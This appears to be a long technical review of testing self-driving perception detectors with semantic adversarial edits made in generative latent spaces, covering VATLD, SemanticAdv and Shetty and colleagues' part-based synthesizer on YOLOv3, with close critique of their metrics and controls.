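# Testing self-driving perception by editing how objects look in a learned latent space

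## Driving perception, latent spaces and adversarial tests

A self-driving car's perception software turns camera images and other sensor data into a list of the things around the car. One way to test it is to change the look of an object it already recognises, using a generative model, and search for a look that makes recognition fail. Suppose a detector, the part of the software that draws boxes around objects and names them, finds a red traffic light in a street photograph. A generative model redraws the light in the same place, slightly darker and less distinctly red, and leaves the rest of the scene unchanged. The detector now misses the light. Gou, Zou and colleagues (2020) ran searches of this kind in *VATLD* on a traffic-light detector of the now dated SSD design, and found it weakest on dark lights of ambiguous colour.

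*A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual system as a chain in which sensing collects the data, perception extracts the objects, planning picks a path, and control steers and brakes. If perception misses a light, the planner picks a path without that information. Some cars instead use a single end-to-end network for perception, planning and control. These cars have no separate detector to score, but a tester can still edit the camera input.

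### What a detector outputs, and how testers score it

For each image, a detector returns a set of boxes, each with a class, such as "red traffic light", and a confidence, a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly the network favours that class. Testers compare these boxes with the true ones, which people have usually drawn by hand, using intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the true box around a light is 20 pixels wide and 40 high, a predicted box of the same size that is 5 pixels too far to the right has an IoU of 0.6. At 8 pixels, the IoU is 0.43. The usual threshold for a correct detection is 0.5, so a shift of three more pixels can change whether a small object counts as detected.

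Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects that it finds. Gou and colleagues give an example with three true boxes and four predicted ones. Only two of the predicted boxes match true boxes, so precision is 2/4 and recall is 2/3.

Precision and recall both depend on the minimum confidence the tester requires to count a box. Average precision (AP) avoids having to choose one. The tester ranks the boxes by confidence and plots precision against recall as each box is added. AP is the area under the curve. Suppose the four boxes in the example have confidences of 0.95, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55, and only the 0.95 and 0.70 boxes are correct. The 0.95 box brings recall to 1/3 at a precision of 1, and the 0.70 box brings it to 2/3 at a precision of 2/3. The detector misses the third object, so AP is 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2/3, or about 0.56.

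Suppose an edit darkens the light that was detected with a confidence of 0.70. If the detector now misses it, AP drops to 0.33. If the detector still finds it, but with a confidence of 0.52, AP drops to 0.50 because a second wrong box now outranks it. AP can therefore fall even when the detector misses nothing. *One Metric to Measure them All* (2020) argues more broadly that three sets of detections with very different precision-recall curves can have the same AP, so AP alone can't be used to tell whether a detector misses objects, invents them or draws its boxes badly.

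Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over classes. *Deep Learning for Generic Object Detection* (2018) explains that the COCO benchmark also averages over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. This is stricter than AP at 0.5 alone, and scores from the two are not comparable. Some papers report AP as a fraction and others as a percentage.

### Rare looks in a fixed test set

An AP figure usually comes from running the detector on a fixed set of labelled recordings. These contain only what the cars happened to drive past, so some objects rarely appear. For *SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026), annotators searched 11 driving datasets by hand over eight months, looking for 90 kinds of rare object and scene. Of the 344,966 images in the training and validation sets, fewer than 250 show any given one of the 30 rarest kinds, and some kinds appear in fewer than 50.

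Fifty images of a rare class cannot cover every distance, angle, colour and kind of light in which the object might appear. Rare looks of common objects are harder to count than rare classes, because labels usually record that a box holds a car, but not that the car is matte brown and under a bridge at dusk.

A generative model can produce such looks on demand, but it learns from much the same kind of recording. *M4World* (2026), which presents a driving-video generator, reports that many of the rare objects of interest appeared in fewer than five training clips. After general training, the model still did not draw them reliably, and its developers had to fine-tune it separately for each rare case. A generator is probably better at showing a common object in an uncommon colour or light than at drawing an object that rarely appears in its training data.

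### Latent codes and the models that decode them

Raw pixels are hard to search over. A 64×64 colour crop of a traffic light holds 12,288 numbers, and almost every combination of values produces static. Images that are meaningful for a task make up a tiny part of the space of possible images, which Riccio and Tonella (2022) call the semantic manifold problem in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*. An encoder network compresses the crop into a short vector, the latent code, and a decoder rebuilds the image from that code. Gou and colleagues used 32 numbers per traffic light. Their decoder was trained only on traffic lights, so a small change to the code tends to produce another traffic light.

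Unless training imposes some structure, each number in the latent code controls a largely arbitrary mix of properties. Disentanglement means arranging the latent space so that changing one part of the code alters one property, such as colour, while others, such as pose, stay fixed. Some models use a separate appearance code for colour, texture and surface detail. Four families of generator recur in this field.

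A variational autoencoder (VAE) trains the encoder and decoder together. The encoder gives a mean and a variance for each number in the code, and training penalises both poor reconstructions and codes that stray from a standard bell curve. This packs the codes together, so a point between two known codes usually decodes to something sensible, though the output is often somewhat blurred.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator network, which turns random codes into images, against a discriminator network, which tries to tell those images from real ones. The generated images are often sharper than a VAE's. But a plain GAN has no encoder, so a tester who wants to edit a particular photograph must first find a code that reproduces it.

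A latent diffusion model compresses images with an autoencoder and learns to remove noise from the compressed versions. To make a picture, it starts from random noise, denoises it over many steps and decodes the result, often guided by a text prompt or a layout of boxes. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) describes searching such a model's latent space for street scenes that cause a car's map-building software to fail.

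A neural radiance field (NeRF) is a neural network that represents an object or scene. It takes a point in space and a viewing direction, and returns a colour and a density. Combining these values along each pixel's line of sight produces an image from any camera position. Versions that also take a latent code can represent many different cars, with one part of the code for shape and another for appearance.

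The test is limited by what its generator can produce. In *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*, Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2025) could not get the VAE in Sinvad, a published test generator, to handle ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The VAE did handle handwritten digits and very small pictures. Riccio and Tonella had earlier replaced the VAE with a large GAN for ImageNet and shown 20 of its images to pairs of human judges. The pairs agreed on ten images and rejected four of those as showing no real object.

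### The test as an optimisation

Write z for the latent code, G(z) for the object that it decodes to, and x ⊕ G(z) for the scene x with that object put back in its place. Let f be the detector, y the true box and class, and L a loss, a number that grows as the detector's output moves away from y. The general test is then:

maximise L( f( x ⊕ G(z) ), y ) over z, subject to z ∈ V

Here V is the set of codes for which y is still the right answer. A simple choice of L is one minus the confidence of the best predicted box that overlaps the true box well enough. A solution that makes the detector fail is a semantic adversarial example, in which people can see and name what changed and the true label stays the same.

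The reverse problem is to find the smallest change that causes a failure. Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering*, compare a pixel version of this problem, which minimises the change to the pixels, with a semantic version, which minimises the change to a vector of scene features such as the colours and positions of cars. An attack algorithm written for pixels can be applied to the semantic version as long as the step from features to image is differentiable. After a search over scene features had moved, turned and recoloured the cars in a synthetic street, a detector failed to find a grey car right in front of the camera.

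Every method has to choose a generator, a search and a constraint. The generator determines which looks are reachable, and the search determines how many of the bad ones turn up for a given amount of computing. The constraint is the hard part because nobody can write V down, so researchers use stand-ins, such as a cap on how far each number in the code may move from its starting value. Jain and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that scene features differ so much in kind that a single measure of distance may not suit them all, and that the measure ought to track human perception as well. Latent codes have the same problem, since a step of the same size may blur the background along one axis and turn a red light amber along another.

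### Pixel noise and simulator settings

The best-known adversarial tests add small amounts of noise directly to the pixels instead of editing a latent code. The noise is commonly limited by an L-infinity bound, which means that no pixel value may change by more than ε. If ε is 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, a value of 200 may end up anywhere from 192 to 208, and people rarely notice the change. The US standards institute NIST (2025) describes the two standard methods. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes which direction raises the loss for each pixel, then moves every pixel in its own direction in one step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and pulls the image back inside the bound after each one.

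Neither method can produce the darker traffic light of the opening case if the dimming lowers the lamp's pixel values by much more than 8. A decoder trained on traffic lights, in turn, is unlikely to produce FGSM noise. The two kinds of test therefore cover different failures. Riccio and Tonella consider pixel noise more relevant to security than to ordinary functional testing, because such patterns rarely occur on the road unless a camera is broken. The pixel bound does have the advantage that changes this small let a tester mostly assume a red light is still a red light.

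Other tests search over hand-written simulator settings. Hamdi, Müller and Ghanem (2020), in *SADA*, tested YOLOv3, a popular detector from 2018, on rendered pictures of 3D models from 12 classes. Eight settings controlled each picture, including the camera's distance and the angles of the camera and the lamp. They rendered 20,000 random combinations of settings per class, kept the 100 on which the detector did worst, and trained a GAN to generate similar combinations for the simulator to render. A combination counted as a failure if the detector's confidence in the true class was 0.3 or less. Averaged over the classes, 80.5% of the combinations from their best version were failures, compared with 45.7% of random ones.

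The detector failed on nearly half of all randomly rendered pictures, so it may be failing because of the renderings or the odd viewpoints themselves. Views from above were the most troublesome. Hamdi and colleagues also attacked a driving network in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, by varying only the camera's height, its pitch and the weather. On all three driving tasks, every combination that the best version of their GAN proposed made the network fail. But a standard regression method did equally well, so the GAN had no advantage with three parameters to vary.

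Simulator settings have readable names, and the object's label is certain because a 3D model of a truck remains a truck from any angle. However, the search can only vary properties that someone has defined as settings. In the YOLOv3 test, the object's colour hardly mattered, but every object had the same semi-metallic material, which leaves out dirt, rust, lettering and most of what makes real vehicles look different from one another. A latent code learned from photographs can cover some of that variation, but its dimensions don't have readable names, and the label is no longer certain after an edit.

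### Access to the detector, and whether the label still holds

A white-box search uses the gradients of the model under test. In a latent search, it follows the loss back through the detector to the image, then through the decoder to the latent code z. (NIST defines the term more strongly, as full knowledge of the system, including its training data.) A black-box search uses only the detector's outputs. It can estimate a gradient by trying many slightly different codes and comparing the detector's confidences, which is far more practical with a code of 32 numbers than with 12,288 pixel values. Testers own the generator, so they have its gradients if it is differentiable, but whether they have the detector's depends on who built the car. If they don't, they can search on a model whose gradients they do have and check whether the cases they find also make the detector fail, an approach called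 transfer.

All of this assumes that the label y is still correct. A label is valid if people still assign the edited object its original class. This is separate from realism, since a crudely altered photograph of a dog can look fake and still plainly show a dog. The opposite case, a realistic image that no longer shows the original class, is a bigger problem for latent searches. Riccio and Tonella ran Sinvad, which changes a latent code one number at a time, on photographs of house numbers, always starting from a 5. Where both human judges agreed, they accepted 90% of the results as house numbers, but only 9% of the accepted images still showed a 5. For the rest, it was not evidence of a fault when the classifier stopped answering "5".

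House numbers at that resolution are hard for people to read too, and on the same task only half the images from a generator that adds only pixel noise kept their labels. On ImageNet photographs, 83% and 100% of the images from the two latent methods kept their labels, but each figure comes from at most 20 images, all starting from the class "pizza". The share of images that lose their labels therefore varies widely with the kind of image, and a tester cannot assume a figure for traffic lights or cars from either result.

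Keeping the latent code close to the training data doesn't help much either, because a 5 can gradually change into a 1 while every image along the way looks like a plausible digit. Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) warn in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* that invalid inputs make test results misleading, and some driving studies have asked people to judge their edited images for that reason. The traffic light in the opening case has the same problem. If the search keeps dimming the lamp, eventually a person could not tell whether it is lit, and a detector that gives it low confidence has not made a mistake.

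## Photographs edited with the detector's gradients

White-box searches use the tested model's gradients to decide how to change the latent code. Early ones used photographs of faces, for which good generators and labelled attributes already existed.

### From face attributes to street scenes

*Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2019) tested a network that classified faces as male or female. It edited the faces with a Fader Network, an encoder and decoder with a separate input for named attributes such as glasses. During training, a second network learns to predict the attributes from the encoded face, and the encoder learns to remove the information that makes this possible. The decoder must then use the attribute input to determine whether to draw glasses. That input is a continuous number, so a gradient search can adjust it.

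The classifier was right on 99.7% of ordinary test photographs. On 500 photographs edited by the search, accuracy was 52% when the search could adjust only glasses, 35% with only age and 14% with only nose shape. With three attributes at once, it was between 1% and 3%. Joshi and colleagues also tried ten random attribute settings per face and kept the one that was worst for the classifier. These random edits used the same Fader Networks, including their decoders, and accuracy stayed between 81% and 96%, so redrawing a face reduced accuracy little by itself.

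The gradient search did not always beat random settings. With a different generator, AttGAN, and five attributes, it left accuracy at 70.4%, while the ten random settings lowered it to 32.8%. The labels may also be wrong after editing, because a change to age or nose shape could affect whether people see a man or a woman, and Joshi and colleagues did not check this with human judges. Their appendix has a few traffic examples, made with an AttGAN trained on time-of-day labels from BDD100k, a large set of American driving scenes. A classifier misclassified some of the edited cars as trucks or traffic signs, but the appendix gives no success rate.

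Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *SemanticAdv*, gave the search much more freedom. Their generator processes a face twice, once with its original attributes and once with one of them changed, such as paler skin. Partway through the generator, each version is a stack of feature maps, which are grids of numbers that roughly keep the layout of the image. The search blends the two stacks, with a separate weight between 0 and 1 for every number in them:

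f* = β ⊙ f_old + (1 − β) ⊙ f_new

β holds the weights, and ⊙ multiplies element by element. The rest of the generator turns f* into an image, and a smoothness penalty keeps neighbouring weights similar.

Their target was face verification, in which a network decides whether two photographs show the same person. The search tried to make an edited photograph match a chosen stranger. Against their main test model, it succeeded in 0.08% of cases when it used a single blending weight for the whole attribute, and in every case when it used the feature maps. Those maps hold about 400,000 numbers, for a picture with fewer than 38,000 pixel values, so it's not surprising that the search found a match. Only the decoder and the smoothness penalty keep the change looking like paler skin. When people saw an original and an edited face for two seconds, they picked the edited one as more reasonable-looking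 in 39% of trials on the strictest setting. If they could not tell the two apart, the figure would be 50%.

In their supplement, Qiu and colleagues also report that, without the search, redrawing the face produced a match at most 0.31% of the time, with or without the new attribute. This control is weaker than it looks because a damaged face rarely matches one particular stranger, so the rate would be near zero even if redrawing made faces much harder to recognise.

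Training against pixel noise did not protect a face classifier from these edits. The classifier had learned to resist changes of up to 8 in each pixel value. It got 46.7% of noisy images right but only 10% of the SemanticAdv ones, which is no better than guessing among the ten people it had to choose from. Whether the edits also fooled other networks depended on the matching threshold. Faces edited to pass a strict threshold on one of two softmax-trained networks passed a looser threshold on other networks in 62% to 89% of cases, but almost none passed when the other networks used the strict threshold too.

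Qiu and colleagues also tried the method on street photographs from the Cityscapes dataset. They tested DRN-D-22, a segmentation network, which labels every pixel with a class instead of drawing boxes. They added a car beside a pedestrian in the scene's layout, used a generator to turn the layout into an image, and searched over the feature maps as before. In one example, the network no longer marked the pedestrian, who was still plainly visible. In another, it labelled a cyclist as a pedestrian.

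The reported success rate of 83.8% is the share of pixels on which the network's output matched the incorrect target map, not the share of pedestrians that vanished. If the measure covers the whole picture, much of the agreement could come from road and buildings that the attack never needed to change. The edit also adds a new object next to the pedestrian, so it tests context more than the pedestrian's appearance.

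Wang, Chen and colleagues came closer to changing one property at a time in *Generating Semantic Adversarial Examples via Feature Manipulation* (2020). They used a VAE with a disentangled code and, in one example, changed only the number that controls line thickness in a handwritten 7 until a classifier read it as a 1. A street photograph is harder to edit this way than a single digit, because the generator must redraw one object inside a busy scene, keep its position and pose, and let the search control only its appearance.

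### Separating an object's shape from its look

In *Towards Automated Testing and Robustification by Semantic Adversarial Data Generation*, Shetty, Fritz and Schiele (2020) built a generator of this kind, which they call a synthesizer, and used it to test the YOLOv3 detector. The synthesizer has a shape encoder, an appearance encoder and a decoder.

The shape encoder takes a 128×128 crop of the object. For each point on a 64×64 grid, it estimates how likely the point is to belong to each of 15 parts, then assigns the point to one of them. These assignments form the binary part map, a stack of yes-or-no masks. Nobody labels the parts, so they need not match what a person would call a wheel or a door. Assigning each point to exactly one part would normally block the gradients, so the encoder uses the Gumbel-softmax, a smooth approximation to a random choice, to let them through.

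A binary mask can hold little information about colour or texture, so the part map mostly encodes shape and pose. Earlier models described each part as a soft oval blob, which works for people, but Shetty and colleagues found that it worked badly for buses and bicycles. They also tried 4, 8 and 32 parts, and chose 15 because the images looked better.

The appearance encoder computes 256 numbers for every point on the same grid and averages them over each part. Each part therefore gets an appearance code of 256 numbers, or 3,840 for the whole object. The averaging discards most of the information about where each colour was within the part.

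The decoder spreads each appearance code over the points of the part it describes. At several resolutions, it uses this filled-in map to set the mean and variance of its internal features, which helps keep small details. It outputs an image of the object and a mask of its outline. To make a white bus red, a tester keeps the white bus's part map and takes the appearance codes from a photograph of a red bus.

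Such a model is hard to train because hardly any pairs of photographs show the same bus in the same pose in two colours, so Shetty and colleagues made their own pairs. An object x has a part map Ω_x and appearance codes V_x, and G is the decoder. T(x) is a copy of x after a simple geometric change, such as a shift or a rotation. The copy has the same colours in a different position, so it should be possible to rebuild it using V_x.

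They also made hybrids, with the appearance of x and the shape of another object y from the same class. No real photograph of a hybrid exists to compare it with. A discriminator judges whether the hybrid looks real, and the appearance encoder reads its codes back off it, which gives V_xy. If the hybrid has kept the look of x, these codes should be good enough to rebuild x. The reconstruction loss combines all this:

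L_r = |x − G(Ω_x, V_x)| + |T(x) − G(Ω_T(x), V_x)| + |x − G(Ω_x, V_xy)|

From left to right, the terms penalise errors in rebuilding the object from its own codes, the shifted copy from the original's appearance codes, and the object from codes extracted from the hybrid. Other losses penalise differences in appearance codes between x, its copy and its hybrid. They also penalise part maps that do not move with the object, errors in the outline, and images that the discriminator classifies as generated.

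To edit a photograph, Shetty and colleagues use an object's labelled box and an inpainting network to replace the object with plausible background. They then paste the synthesizer's version into the same place. Every step from the appearance codes to the detector's loss is differentiable, as a white-box search requires.

### Limiting the search to mixes of real objects

If the search can move the appearance codes anywhere, it often ends up at codes that the decoder turns into unrealistic images. The detector fails on those too, but a tester learns little from that. The set V of permitted codes in the general test needs a workable definition, and Shetty and colleagues define it through other objects. For each edit they sample n real objects of the same class, called templates, and encode them. The appearance code for part k of the edited object must then be a weighted average of the templates'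 codes for that part:

V_k = α_k¹ V_k¹ + α_k² V_k² + … + α_kⁿ V_kⁿ

The weights α are positive and sum to 1, so the code stays inside the convex hull of the templates, the region a rubber band stretched around them would enclose.

The search adjusts unrestricted numbers called logits, which the softmax function turns into weights by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. Suppose one part of a car has three templates, from a red, a white and a black car, with logits of 2, 0 and 0. Since e² is about 7.39 and e⁰ is 1, the total is 9.39 and the weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. Real codes have 256 numbers, but if they had only two, with (1, 0) for red, (0, 1) for white and (0, 0) for black, the mixed code would be (0.79, 0.11), which is mostly red.

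Suppose the gradient shows that raising the white logit and lowering the other two would increase the detector's loss. According to Shetty and colleagues' supplement, each step moves every logit by exactly 0.5, whatever the size of its gradient. After one step, the logits become 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5, the weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the code (0.67, 0.24). The search takes ten such steps and keeps the version with the highest loss. They fixed the step size because YOLOv3's confidence is often close to 1, where the gradients are tiny and an ordinary gradient search tends to get stuck.

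Each part has its own weights, so three templates give 45 logits. One part of the car can turn white while another stays red. This allows many more looks, including combinations no real car has.

The convex hull doesn't guarantee that the label stays valid, because a mix of two good codes can still decode to a smeared image. It seems to have worked fairly well in practice, and human judges accepted the original class for 93% of the edited objects they rated. But it limits what the test can find. If none of the templates is matte brown, the search probably won't produce a matte brown car. The choice of templates therefore matters as much as the search when testing for rare looks.

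The search also needs to know what kind of failure to aim for. YOLOv3 gives each box an objectness score, for whether it contains any object at all, and separate scores for the classes. Shetty and colleagues weight the two losses with a number λ between 0 and 1:

L_det = λ L_obj + (1 − λ) L_cls

At λ = 1, the search is optimized only to make the detector miss the object, and at λ = 0, only to make it misclassify the object. The search leaves out the loss for the box's position and size because appearance doesn't affect it directly and including it often made the search unstable.

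In one example, YOLOv3 detected a bird in the original photograph with a confidence of 0.89. Its confidence was 0.91 on the synthesizer's first version, before any search. After four search steps, the bird had a different colour and the confidence was 0.79. After six steps, the detector classified the bird as a dog, and by the eighth it also detected a frisbee, apparently because of a yellow circle on the bird's body.

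### The results on YOLOv3

Shetty and colleagues produced three sets of 37,000 edited COCO photographs. They picked objects at random, excluding those smaller than 32 pixels or covering more than 30% of the image. In the first set, the search changes only the appearance of one object per photograph. In the second, it can also move and resize that object. In the third, it can make all of these changes to two objects. The mAP figures use an IoU threshold of 0.5.

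| What the search could change | mAP (%) | Drop (points) | Edited objects with lower confidence (%) | Untouched objects with lower confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (real photographs) | 81.2 | – | – | – |
| Appearance of one object | 62.4 | 18.8 | 75.0 | 58.6 |
| Appearance and position of one object | 59.5 | 21.7 | 77.7 | 59.3 |
| Appearance and position of two objects | 46.5 | 34.7 | 77.1 | 61.5 |

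These are large drops for ten steps of search, but the paper overstates them in two places. In the abstract, Shetty and colleagues say that YOLOv3 lost more than 20 points when they changed the appearance of a single object. It lost 18.8 points when they changed only appearance, and more than 20 only when they also changed position. They also describe the result for two objects as a 57% drop, and Shetty (2021) repeats the figure in a doctoral thesis, *Adversarial Content Manipulation for Analyzing and Improving Model Robustness*. But a fall from 81.2 to 46.5 is a drop of 43%, and 57% is the share that remains.

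To build the two-object set, Shetty and colleagues synthesised a second object and put it in an empty spot whenever a photograph had only one suitable object. This makes the set harder to compare with the others.

The last two columns of the table also need careful reading, because Shetty and colleagues count an edit as a success if the detector's confidence in the object falls by any amount, even from 0.95 to 0.94. Edits that only changed the scores at random would still count as successes for about half of the objects. The 59% for untouched objects is therefore not much evidence that the edits harmed their detection, though the detector did do worse on some of them. In one photograph, it labelled both an edited cow and the unedited cow beside it as horses.

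More surprisingly, the detector's confidence did not fall at all for about a quarter of the edited objects, even though the search used the detector's gradients. A redrawn object may sometimes be easier to recognise than the original. In one example, the detector's confidence in a dog rose from 0.82 in the photograph to 0.93 when the synthesizer redrew it, before the search had changed anything.

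The combined success rates imply that the edited object was only about 15% of the objects in a typical one-object set. If the detector had missed every edited object and its other detections had stayed the same, it would have lost about 15% of its recall. The relative drop in mAP was larger. This may be partly because a mislabeled object counts as two errors. A bird labeled as a dog, for example, is both a missed bird and a false dog detection. Averaging over classes may also contribute, because for some classes the edited object is often the only one in the photograph.

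For comparison, Shetty and colleagues attacked the same detector with pixel noise, using PGD to change only the pixels in one object's box. With a noise limit of 8, mAP fell to 58.7, close to the 59.5 for editing appearance and position together. With a limit of 4, it fell to 70.1. Editing appearance alone gave 62.4, which is between the two noise results. A limit of 32 lowered mAP to 44.0, so a tester who wanted only the lowest score, and did not need to see what had changed, could use more noise.

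### How the edits caused failures

Shetty and colleagues looked through the failures in the set where one object was moved and repainted, and described four mechanisms. They don't say how common each one was.

Camouflage makes an object blend into its background until the detector misses it. Examples include a frisbee, a fire hydrant and a stop sign. The stop sign is the most relevant to driving, but camouflage also puts the label most in doubt, because a person would also struggle to find an object that matches its background well enough.

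Occlusion happens when the search moves the edited object so that it partly covers another one, which the detector then misses. In one example the missed object is a traffic light. This is a real weakness, but it doesn't depend on how the edited object looks, so it can't occur when the search only changes appearance.

In other cases, a small change of colour or texture makes the detector misclassify the object. It labels a cow as a horse after a change of colour, and a person as a dog after a slight change of hue. Shetty and colleagues take this as a sign that detectors rely on false links between classes and simple colours or textures. That fits the examples, but a proper test would have to change only the colour.

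The remaining mechanism involves the surroundings. When an edit turns a dog near some sheep white, the detector classifies it as a sheep. In other edited photographs, it classifies a falling person as an aeroplane and a surfboard as a boat. The edits make these objects less distinctive, and the detector seems to rely instead on what usually appears in such a scene. The method seems most useful for finding this kind of failure, because a fixed test set would rarely contain the same dog in the same field in both brown and white.

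### How much of the drop came from the search

YOLOv3 scored 81.2 on the real photographs partly because they came from COCO's training set, so it had already learned from them. On COCO's test images, the baseline detector scored 46.1. Even after the appearance edits, the detector did better on these photographs than on new, unedited ones. The two sets of images differ in other ways, since the edited photographs all had to contain an object of suitable size, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 35 points.

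This matters because a network that has seen a particular bus many times during training may do worse on a redrawn, slightly blurred copy of it, whatever the copy's colour. Some of the 18.8 points could come from this loss of familiarity rather than from any difficulty with brown or white buses.

Editing may do damage of its own. The inpainting network can leave traces around the object, and the pasted outline can be slightly wrong. Resolution may also be a cause. The detector worked on 416×416-pixel images, where a square object covering 30% of the area measures about 228×228. The synthesizer draws everything at 128×128, so it has to enlarge such an object almost 1.8 times, and fine detail is lost.

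The obvious control is to remove each object, redraw it with its own appearance codes, paste it back and measure mAP before any search. The paper, its supplement and Shetty's thesis do not report this number. The only evidence is example images of objects at step zero, where the detector's confidence mostly stays the same or rises. That is mildly reassuring, but Shetty and colleagues chose these examples to show the search at work, so they may not be typical.

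A second control would replace the optimised mixes of templates with random ones. If random repainting lowered the detector's score by 15 points, the gradients would be adding very little. Joshi and colleagues made a similar comparison on faces and found that the search usually caused most of the drop in performance. The same may well be true of YOLOv3, but their result doesn't establish that, because the faces filled the whole frame and there was no inpainting or pasting. The 18.8-point drop combines the effects of the search and the redrawing, and it's not clear how much each contributes.

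### Driving scenes and newer detectors

COCO is a collection of everyday photographs, including kitchens, animals and sports as well as streets. The mAP figures average over its 80 classes. Shetty and colleagues give no separate results for cars, stop signs or traffic lights, so readers can't tell whether the edits affected cars more or less than other classes. In one example, the detector labels a repainted car as a truck. mAP counts both this error and a missed car as failures, although a planner might treat a truck in much the same way as a car, and missing the car would be far more serious.

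They also ran the search on BDD100k, to make training images for a driving version of YOLOv3, but did not report how far the edits lowered its mAP. They found that, unlike on COCO, the search often had to make drastic and unrealistic changes before the detector confused one class with another, because BDD100k has only ten classes and they are very different from each other. Setting λ to 1, so that the search only tried to hide the object, gave more realistic images. This suggests that missed objects are a better target for driving tests than misclassified ones, and they are also the more useful failure to know about.

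Shetty's thesis later tests driving perception directly, but by changing the weather instead of objects. Shetty searched over nine settings in the CARLA simulator, including fog, rain and the height of the sun, for conditions in which a segmentation model failed. Because CARLA is not differentiable, Shetty compared a sampling method that needs no gradient with methods that estimate one. The sampling method worked better.

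YOLOv3 dates from 2018, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the 2020 test, with its part maps and convex hull, on a current detector or on driving footage. Some work from 2026 has the same aim but uses diffusion models. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) describes a search for realistic images that keep their true label but still cause failures, and it covers one-stage detectors, the family that includes YOLOv3. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes repainting whole vehicles so that detectors fail on them but people notice nothing odd.

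Better generators have not removed the need to keep the search among plausible images. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* starts its search from the latent code of a real driving scene and tests only nearby codes. An added loss, based on the image-and-text model CLIP, steers the changes towards shadows and road texture. These constraints serve the same purpose as Shetty and colleagues' templates, but the method changes the look of the whole scene, so it can't show how one repainted car would affect a detector.

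## Searches that use only the detector's outputs

Shetty and colleagues could follow the loss back through YOLOv3 because they had its weights, but people testing a production car may not have its detector's weights. *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023) reports interviews with people in the Swedish car industry, partly about how companies develop machine-learning models with partners and suppliers. A supplier can deliver a working detector without sharing its weights. Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026), in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, add that testers may also lack access where privacy is a concern. A test that needs only outputs also works on any detector.

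Searching without gradients takes many more runs of the tested model. In *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026) searched a face generator's 9,088 controls for those that most affected a classifier's output. With gradients, this took about 5.5 seconds per image. Without them, it took about 140 seconds, because they had to change each control separately and run the classifier 9,088 times. The controls found this way also had less effect. Changing them lowered the classifier's raw score by 0.06 on average, compared with 0.51 for the controls found with plain gradients.

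A code of 32 numbers makes the problem much smaller. VATLD, the 2020 system by Gou and colleagues behind the traffic-light example at the start, uses a code of this size and relies only on the detector's outputs.

### A 32-number code for traffic lights

Gou and colleagues, who all worked at the car-parts supplier Bosch, cut 10,683 lights out of the training images in a public Bosch dataset and resized them to 64×64 pixels. They trained a β-VAE on these crops. A β-VAE is a VAE that multiplies the KL divergence, the penalty on codes that stray from a standard bell curve, by a number β. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) explains that values above 1 usually give a more disentangled code but often a less faithful reconstruction, because less information gets through the code.

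VATLD's loss has four terms. Write o for the original crop and õ for its reconstruction:

L = MSE(o, õ) + γ |D_KL − C| + μ CE(y, ỹ) + ν Σ ‖φ_l(o) − φ_l(õ)‖²

MSE is the mean squared difference between their pixels. The next term pulls the KL divergence towards a target C instead of towards zero. Gou and colleagues raised C to 20 during training and set γ to 100 to penalize missing the target heavily. A KL divergence of 20 nats is about 29 bits of information per light, which leaves little room for fine detail.

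The remaining terms use a small network that Gou and colleagues first trained to classify the colour of a light. The cross-entropy CE is large when this network, given the reconstruction, assigns a low probability to the true colour y. The final sum compares the network's feature maps φ_l for the two images layer by layer, so it penalises some differences that barely affect the average pixel error. The weights μ and ν were 4 and 1.

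None of these terms assigns colour or darkness to a particular number in the code, so people have to work out what each number does by looking at how the lights change as it varies.

### Estimating a gradient from 512 guesses

The search starts from a light that the detector finds. It changes the light's code, decodes it, puts the new light back into the street photograph and scores the detector's output. The score is the highest confidence among predicted boxes that overlap the true box with an IoU of at least 0.5, or 0 if there are none. A score below 0.5 counts as a failure.

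For simplicity, Gou and colleagues treat the detector's output as either "traffic light" or "background". A red light that the detector mistakes for a green one therefore still counts as found, although that error would matter a great deal for planning. The simplification does make the label easier to preserve, because the edited object only has to remain a traffic light of any colour.

The direction of the search comes from natural evolution strategies, a way of estimating a gradient from random trials. Gou and colleagues draw K = 512 random vectors σ_k from a standard bell curve, multiply each by δ = 0.5 and add it to the code. They decode the 512 codes, paste each light into the scene and run the detector on it. Then they subtract the mean from the 512 scores and divide by their standard deviation. With f̂_k for the normalised scores, the estimate is:

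∇ = (1 / Kδ) Σ σ_k f̂_k

Suppose the code had only one number, for brightness, and there were four trials instead of 512. The random values are 1, −1, 0.5 and −0.5, and the detector's scores are 0.90, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.70. Normalised, the scores are about 1.34, −1.34, 0.45 and −0.45. Multiplying each by its random value and adding the products gives 3.13, and dividing by 4 × 0.5 gives a gradient of about 1.57. Brighter lights score higher, so the search should make the light darker.

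Each step subtracts 0.01 times the gradient from the code, so brightness falls by about 0.016 per step. The search takes up to 500 steps and tests the decoded light after each one. No number in the code may move more than two standard deviations from its starting value. In the example, brightness would reach this limit after 128 steps if the detector had not missed the light by then.

Gou and colleagues estimate the gradient only once per light, so all the steps go in the same direction, except that a number stops changing when it reaches its cap. They describe the method as based on FGSM, which they preferred to PGD because estimating a new gradient takes a lot of computation. However, their published algorithm uses the gradient itself and not just its signs. Even with one estimate per light, the estimates alone took about 3.7 million runs of the detector for the 7,286 lights they tested.

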